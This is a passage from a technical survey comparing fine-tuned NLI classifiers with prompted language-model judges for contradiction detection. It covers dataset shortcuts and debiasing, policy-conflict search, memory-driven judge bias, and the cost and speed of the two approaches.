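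The only language model they prompted, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.45 with two examples of each label. It is a weak baseline by current standards because it has only eight billion parameters, they switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and they included only two abstracts in each prompt, although some claims cite more. The result shows that a small fine-tuned classifier can beat a small prompted language model, but it is too narrow to establish that fine-tuning beats prompting in general.

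On 360 examples held out from the training data, DeBERTa did much better, with a weighted F1 of 0.75. For contradictions alone, its precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.82. The table breaks this down. (The paper's table of errors has its two axes labelled the wrong way round, since the counts match the reported precision and recall only when swapped.)

| Correct label | Labelled contradiction | Labelled entailment | Labelled unverifiable |
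|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (137) | 113 | 17 | 7 |
| Entailment (134) | 15 | 106 | 13 |
| Unverifiable (89) | 7 | 29 | 53 |

Only 7 of the 89 unverifiable claims were misclassified as contradictions, while 29 were misclassified as entailments. MultiNLI models, by contrast, nearly always chose contradiction for unrelated sentences. The comparison is rough, because an abstract cited for a claim is at least on the same subject. But a few thousand examples from the target domain may be enough to teach a model when to choose "neither" there.

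The fall from 0.75 to 0.58 on the test set is a reason for caution. The training data includes early batches limited to claims on which a language model and an expert agreed, whereas a second and sometimes a third expert reviewed the harder claims in the test set. The organisers also had a language model falsify most of the claims, so a fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise falsified text. A model trained on constructed contradictions can fail badly on natural ones, as Chu and colleagues' BART did when it found none of the 24 natural contradictions.

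One way to check whether a model still relies on shortcuts is to test it without the source. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a DeBERTa fine-tuned to detect false answers in HaluEval, a collection of correct and false outputs. It had an F1 of 0.97 on question answering. When the researchers deleted the source passage from the test inputs and left only the question and the answer, F1 fell only to 0.96. The model hardly needed the source, so its original score is not evidence that it can tell when an answer contradicts its source. The researchers suggest that the false answers contain names or numbers that are implausible even without the passage. Their test works like the hypothesis-only baseline, and it shows that the problem found in SNLI also occurs in a dataset made years later.

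### Gains on challenge sets and losses on ordinary data

Debiasing usually costs some accuracy on the dataset the model was trained on. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Method | Gain where the shortcut fails | Loss on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, BERT (Clark and colleagues) | 6.8 on HANS | 0.7 |
| Product of experts, BERT (Clark and colleagues) | 5.5 on HANS | 1.3 |
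| Product of experts, BERT (Ravuru and Srivastava) | 11.4 on HANS | 0.9 |
| Worst-group loss, BERT (Sagawa and colleagues) | 11.3 in the worst group | 1.4 |
| Rewritten premises only, ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 17.5 in consistency | 5.3 |
| Rewritten premises mixed with SNLI, ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 17.5 in consistency | 1.0 |

A loss of about one point is acceptable. The ordinary test pairs contain the same artifacts as the training pairs, so a model that stops using those artifacts should lose some points even if it interprets the sentences as well as before. Clark and colleagues also point out a real drawback, which is that the main model learns little from pairs that the bias-only model already classifies correctly. This effectively reduces its training data.

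The gains cannot be used to rank the methods, because each method was tested on different examples, built around the shortcut it targets. Reducing reliance on one shortcut may not help with other difficulties. BERT trained with Ravuru and Srivastava's product of experts still got 23% to 30% of ANLI pairs right, below the third expected from guessing. Debiasing can also make a model worse at zero-shot classification. BERT's accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 66.8% to 61.0% after debiasing, although the result varied by several points between training runs.

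### Whether a new shortcut replaces the old one

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that researchers cannot succeed in removing shortcuts from data. In their example, a training set of four phrases labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

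One could also balance the two-word phrases by adding each one again with the opposite label. "Very good" would then be positive half the time and negative half the time, and a model could learn nothing from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and still keep enough of the meaning. They write that, in practice, dataset builders filter out the examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then find subtler patterns. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years.

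Román Jaimes's rewritten pairs balance "nobody is" between entailment and contradiction, but the phrase still appears only in pairs that are not neutral. Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar problem when they retrained only BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Removing the suspicious patterns from a pair changed the model's predictions 62% less than it had before retraining, so by that measure the model relied on them much less. But its accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word fell from 62% to 38%, so it made more of the mistakes that those patterns were supposed to explain.

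But the product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by nine points, so every group must have ended up above the old minimum. BERT therefore did not simply learn the opposite rule, never to choose contradiction when it saw a negation word. If it had, its accuracy on real contradictions with negation would have collapsed, and they would have become the worst group. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise, but they object to treating it as a complete solution.

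They would rather have models recognise when the context is insufficient and then abstain or ask the user. A contradiction detector would then give no verdict on pairs like RefNLI's two statements about a directorial debut until it is clear who "he" is.

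## Language models prompted to judge contradictions

One way to get a contradiction detector that can answer "unclear" is to prompt a general language model. The prompt can instruct the model to give that answer if a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and to report a contradiction only if both texts describe the same event. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge.

Language models prompted as judges have outperformed NLI classifiers in several tests. They reported far fewer false contradictions on RefNLI and when comparing answers with their sources. On the scientific claims of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, Qwen3 8B had a macro-F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.32 for the DeBERTa classifier. In all these tests, someone had already chosen which texts to compare, whereas an organisation that wants to know whether its policies conflict must first find the clauses that might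 conflict.

### Finding conflicts in a set of policies

*CLASH* (2026), by Abdullah As Sami, Youjian Tang and colleagues, describes a system for this search. The system treats two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no single course of action would satisfy both. So a leave policy for lecturers doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both.

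One of the test collections has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs, so the first stage picks out candidates. For each clause, GPT-5 mini writes a sentence explaining what the clause does and whom it applies to, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. It also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original. The program then finds the 50 clauses most similar to the original and ranks each of these, $x$, by

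$$\text{score}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(e_c, e_x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(e_h, e_x)$$

where $e_c$, $e_h$ and $e_x$ are the embeddings of the original clause, the imaginary one and the candidate. If the original forbids employees to schedule leave in their final two weeks, the imaginary clause allows it, and its embedding should lie close to any real clause that does too. Keeping the 25 best matches for each clause leaves about 31,000 different pairs. GPT-5 mini screens these and keeps any that might conflict. In this collection 490 survived, including 92 of the 100 known contradictions.

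In the second stage, a language model judges each surviving pair again, this time with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair. Policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next, and without the exception the rule can seem to contradict a clause elsewhere.

Real policies don't come with their contradictions labelled, so As Sami and colleagues wrote most of the contradictions in the policy tests themselves. They took 100 clauses from a local government's personnel policies and 50 from the regulations of the University of South Florida, wrote a conflicting clause for each, and placed it in the same document or a different one. The table shows how well each model judged the candidates from the first stage.

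| Model | Surrounding clauses | Local government: found (of 100) | False alarms | F1 | University: found (of 50) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base (NLI) | no | 62 | 41 | 0.611 | 38 | 74 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 81 | 29 | 0.771 | 43 | 29 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1 | yes | 76 | 5 | 0.840 | 43 | 6 | 0.869 |
| Mistral Large | no | 77 | 48 | 0.684 | 40 | 37 | 0.630 |
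| Mistral Large | yes | 71 | 19 | 0.747 | 40 | 11 | 0.792 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | no | 74 | 31 | 0.722 | 40 | 46 | 0.588 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | yes | 69 | 14 | 0.754 | 41 | 44 | 0.607 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | no | 92 | 214 | 0.453 | 50 | 506 | 0.165 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | yes | 65 | 9 | 0.747 | 32 | 13 | 0.674 |

Giving GPT-5.1 the surrounding clauses reduced its false alarms on the local government's policies from 29 to 5, but also made it miss five more real contradictions. Without those clauses, Phi-4 accepted every candidate contradiction in both collections and did worse than DeBERTa, so language models are not always better judges than NLI models.

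DeBERTa's input did not include the surrounding clauses, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-5.1 without context. This reduces the gap on the local government's policies from 23 points to 16. But DeBERTa judged only pairs that GPT-5 mini had already screened. On all 1.5 million pairs, it would have raised many more false alarms.

The third collection consists of 52 non-disclosure agreements. People had already marked which passages contradict statements from a fixed list, such as that the recipient may keep some confidential information, so nobody had to invent contradictions. GPT-5.1 found 333 of the 409 contradictions with three false alarms, an F1 of 0.894, and Llama-4 Maverick scored slightly higher, at 0.921. DeBERTa-v3-base found 212 with 664 false alarms, an F1 of 0.330, and a larger DeBERTa trained on more inference data scored 0.335. Part of this gap comes from the screening, since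 DeBERTa had to score every statement against every clause, while the language models judged only 1,084 candidates. The maximum F1 for NLI given in the paper's abstract, 0.340, fits the agreements but not the policies, where DeBERTa reached F1 scores of 0.611 and 0.469.

The policy results may not carry over to accidental conflicts. The search step invents a contradiction for each clause, much as the researchers did to build the test, so it may work better on planted conflicts than on accidental ones. The researchers also ignored a false alarm if either of its clauses closely matched one from a known contradiction, which excluded 184 of the 398 wrong candidates on the local government's policies. Some of those 184 may be real conflicts, since a planted clause can contradict more than one rule, but precision is probably lower than the table shows. On the same policies, the judges found 82%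 to 94% of the planted contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

The system did find five contradictions that the researchers confirmed by hand, three in the university's regulations and two in a US Department of Defense personnel manual. One university regulation bars employees without permanent status from filing a grievance over their dismissal, while another lets them file one if the university has applied a regulation wrongly. Nobody knows how many real conflicts the system missed. Such conflicts may not be rare in large collections. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, based on a manual check of the results of such a search.

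### Asking for every conflict at once

A whole policy fits into one prompt, so As Sami and colleagues tried the simpler approach of giving Mistral Large and Llama-4 Maverick one document at a time and asking for all its contradictions. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions within documents, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct. Their F1 was between 0.20 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for the two-stage system on the same contradictions. The paper doesn't report this test for GPT-5.1, which might do better.

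Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, found a similar weakness in 14 open models. Each model received two accounts of the same event or topic and had to extract all the shared information, all the conflicts, and everything that appeared in only one account. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had an F1 of 48.6% on conflicts, compared with 61.1% on shared information and over 75% on information found in only one account. When the researchers supplied the sentence pairs, even small models were much better at recognising a conflict. The models mainly struggled to match up the sentences, which CLASH does in its first stage.

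Fine-tuning helps with this. A Qwen3 8B model trained on such extractions beat the untrained Qwen3.6-35B by about five points on conflicts. However, other language models produced the training and test labels, and human checkers agreed with those labels least often on conflicts, at 83%.

Letting the judge search for more evidence did not help in CLASH. On the local government's policies, an agent with search tools reached an F1 of at most 0.690, compared with 0.840 for GPT-5.1 with a fixed window of surrounding clauses. The researchers think the extra text gave the model unrelated material that it used to explain conflicts away.

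### Pairs with too little information

NLI classifiers' main fault is that they confuse "neutral" with "contradiction", and prompting a language model reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to check each new passage against similar passages before adding it to a document collection. The prompt included eight worked examples and instructions to look for claims about the same entity, quantity and period before deciding whether they disagree.

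The judge had an F1 of 95.0% on 1,050 pairs from SICK and 81.2% on 1,050 pairs from FEVER. On FEVER, it flagged as contradictions 11.3% of the pairs in which the evidence supports the claim and 30.7% of those with too little information to decide. Precision is still 79% because the FEVER sample contains only 150 undecidable pairs alongside 450 contradictions. With 450 of each, it would fall to about 66%, and a search through documents turns up far more undecidable pairs than that.

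A second prompt, meant to be stricter, told the model to report a contradiction only if the entity, period and attribute all matched and the values were incompatible. It still flagged 49% of SICK's neutral pairs, so stating the conditions did not ensure that the model applied them. Recall also fell from 86% to 52% when the new passage contained six claims instead of one, probably because the prompt led the model to compare only one pair of claims.

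Results on longer texts were mixed. When the researchers uploaded documents and altered versions of them as PDFs, 95.1% of the judge's flags were right and it found 78.7% of the conflicts. Many of its misses were passages that differed in one name or number, which the judge detected but classified as unimportant. On 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, the judge found 75% of the explicit ones and 54% of those that take some reasoning. About one in six of the 190 pairs was too dissimilar to pass the search filter, so the whole system would have caught 59.5%.

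The judge's stated confidence did not help in trading precision against recall. It was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every conflict verdict on FEVER and SICK, so the threshold of 0.40 never changed an outcome.

### Answers from memory instead of the premise

NLI classifiers pick up biases from the habits of crowdworkers, and language models have another source of bias in what they learned about the world during training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each hypothesis was true on its own. They then replaced the statement in the premise with an unrelated one about the same people or things, so that the hypothesis no longer followed. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

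The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true: 1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. About a tenth of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, which may explain a little of this. But a second experiment also suggests that the models relied on memory. Replacing the names in a pair with other well-known names lowered GPT-3.5's recall from 92% to 55%, even though the inference stayed the same. The models also did much worse when the correct label went against what they took to be true. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on pairs where memory gave the right answer and 11 on the rest.

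The effect resembles that of annotation artifacts, because in both cases the hypothesis alone influences the label. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that annotation artifacts come from labelled datasets, while this bias comes from pre-training. Cleaning up an inference dataset would therefore not remove the pre-training bias.

McKenna and colleagues merged neutral with contradiction, so their figures don't show how many contradictions the models would miss or falsely report. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate agreed with the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type and still told the judges to follow it. The table gives accuracy on SciQ,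 a set of science questions, and on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions.

| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, swapped | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
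| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

In most of the new errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference, which amounts to reporting a contradiction between two texts that agree. For example, if an old annual report and a chatbot's answer both name a former chief executive, a judge with this bias may mark the answer wrong because its training data names the current one. The random swaps overstate the problem for ordinary documents, since some of the new references were absurd. GPT-4o lost 22 points on SciQ when the swapped references were plausible wrong answers, compared with 49 when they were random.

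GPT-5 lost no more than three points on any of the four datasets. Models trained to reason before answering also did much better than their ordinary versions, although asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

A stricter test uses syllogisms, in which only the form of the argument should matter. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional logic, despite its false conclusion. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions, but 61% of those with false ones. Their measure of the content effect averages this gap with the corresponding gap for invalid arguments. It is 0 if plausibility has no influence and 1 if plausibility alone determines the answer. Reasoning before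 answering reduced the content effect from 0.21 to below 0.02 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 still find the bias, mostly in models that answer without reasoning. It was common enough that SemEval, a yearly set of shared tests in language processing, made it the subject of a 2026 task. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes that task. None of these results covers a model newer than GPT-5.

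### Contradiction tests on models from 2026

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in October 2026, along with five decision models. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each, much like an NLI classifier, without writing any text. One test used 1,646 documents and chains of reasoning, about a third of which contradict themselves. GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, and the best decision model, Perplexity Decider, had 73.3%. The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so it might do better if it could reason first.

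In a second test, the models checked 2,675 responses against their source material. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% but made opposite errors.

| Model | Flawed responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Precision if 1% of responses are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 3% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 18% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two. This test counts unsupported statements as flaws, as well as contradictory ones.)

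GPT-6 Sol would suit a user who must catch every contradiction and has people to check what it flags. For most searches, it would raise too many false alarms to manage, and using a newer model does not change that.

Disagreements between experts are also difficult to judge. For *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues had specialists mark contradictions in 800 pairs of peer reviews, each pair about a single research paper. The specialists found at least one contradiction in 352 of the pairs.

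| System | Contradictory pairs missed | Other pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ContraSciView, an earlier classifier for pairs of review sentences | 39.2% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 37.4% | 23.7% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| IMPACT, several models that debate each case | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| TIDE, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on IMPACT's output | 37.7% | 30.5% |

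GPT-5.2 improves on the old classifier by ten points in one column and less than four in the other. The false alarm rates would be lower on randomly chosen reviews, because GPT-4o mini had selected all 800 pairs as likely contradictions. The debating system made the fewest errors of either kind, but it needed many more calls to a model.

Prompted models can also be too cautious. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), their most common error on informal and scientific claims is answering "not enough information" too often. Searches for such claims often retrieve evidence that is only loosely related and too weak for a confident verdict, which may explain some of these errors. A team that switches from an NLI classifier to a prompted model may still get fewer false contradictions but miss more real ones, and should measure both errors on its own documents.

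### Cost, speed and reproducibility

Prices depend mainly on the length of the text. Liu and colleagues' figures are for whole documents and chains of reasoning. *HalluJudge* (2026) measured the cost of checking comments on computer code, with prompts of about 3,000 tokens. *Our Own Jev* (2026) priced two judges that its developers ran on their own hardware to assess recorded sessions.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 judgements | Time per judgement |
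|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (Liu and colleagues) | $2.72 | 2.2 seconds |
| Perplexity Decider (Liu and colleagues) | $0.02 | 0.3 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 (*HalluJudge*) | about $4 | not given |
| Gemini 3 (*HalluJudge*) | about $9 | not given |
| Self-hosted, 27 billion parameters (*Our Own Jev*) | $0.62 | 0.6 seconds |
| Self-hosted, 4 billion parameters (*Our Own Jev*) | $0.06 | 0.2 seconds |

A few dollars per thousand judgments is cheap for checking a chatbot's answers but expensive for comparing documents sentence by sentence. Twenty documents of 50 sentences each form 475,000 pairs of sentences from different documents. If each prompt has 300 tokens and each answer 20, judging them all with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $380 at October 2026 prices, and more if the model reasons first. Perplexity Decider would cost about $3. In CLASH, GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds, running ten requests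 at a time. At that rate, 475,000 pairs would take about 20 hours. This is why CLASH sends only a few hundred pairs to its final judge.

Running an NLI classifier takes only computing time. The DeBERTa model in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. MiniLM, a similar but smaller model, took 13 milliseconds per item in *PoQ-Judge* (2026). At that speed, the 475,000 pairs would take under two hours. Much of this advantage depends on the hardware. In a test by Zahweh and colleagues, a model that scores two texts together took 3.7 seconds to rank 20 passages on a laptop without a graphics processor, while GPT-4o mini took 1.6 seconds over the internet.

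Results are easier to reproduce with a saved checkpoint such as BART-MNLI, which gives practically the same scores for the same pair years later. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted language model, and even a fixed version can give different answers between runs. Open language models avoid the first problem. However, reproducible verdicts can still be wrong, since BART-MNLI will also repeat its false contradictions.

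A small classifier remains the better choice when there are too many pairs for a language model to judge, when the texts must stay on a modest local machine, or when an auditor must be able to reproduce every score. It also makes sense when there are a few thousand labelled pairs from the same kind of document to train on, as in the SciHal competition, where a fine-tuned DeBERTa beat a prompted Qwen3-8B. Without such training, a classifier is riskier. In *PoQ-Judge*, which rates the quality of answers, the scores of an unmodified NLI-trained DeBERTa correlated at −0.36 with the correct ratings, while a DeBERTa trained for the task reached 0.75.

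If the classifier only screens pairs for a judge, its most important error is rejecting real contradictions, because the judge never receives those pairs. To estimate how many it rejects, someone has to read a sample of the rejected pairs.
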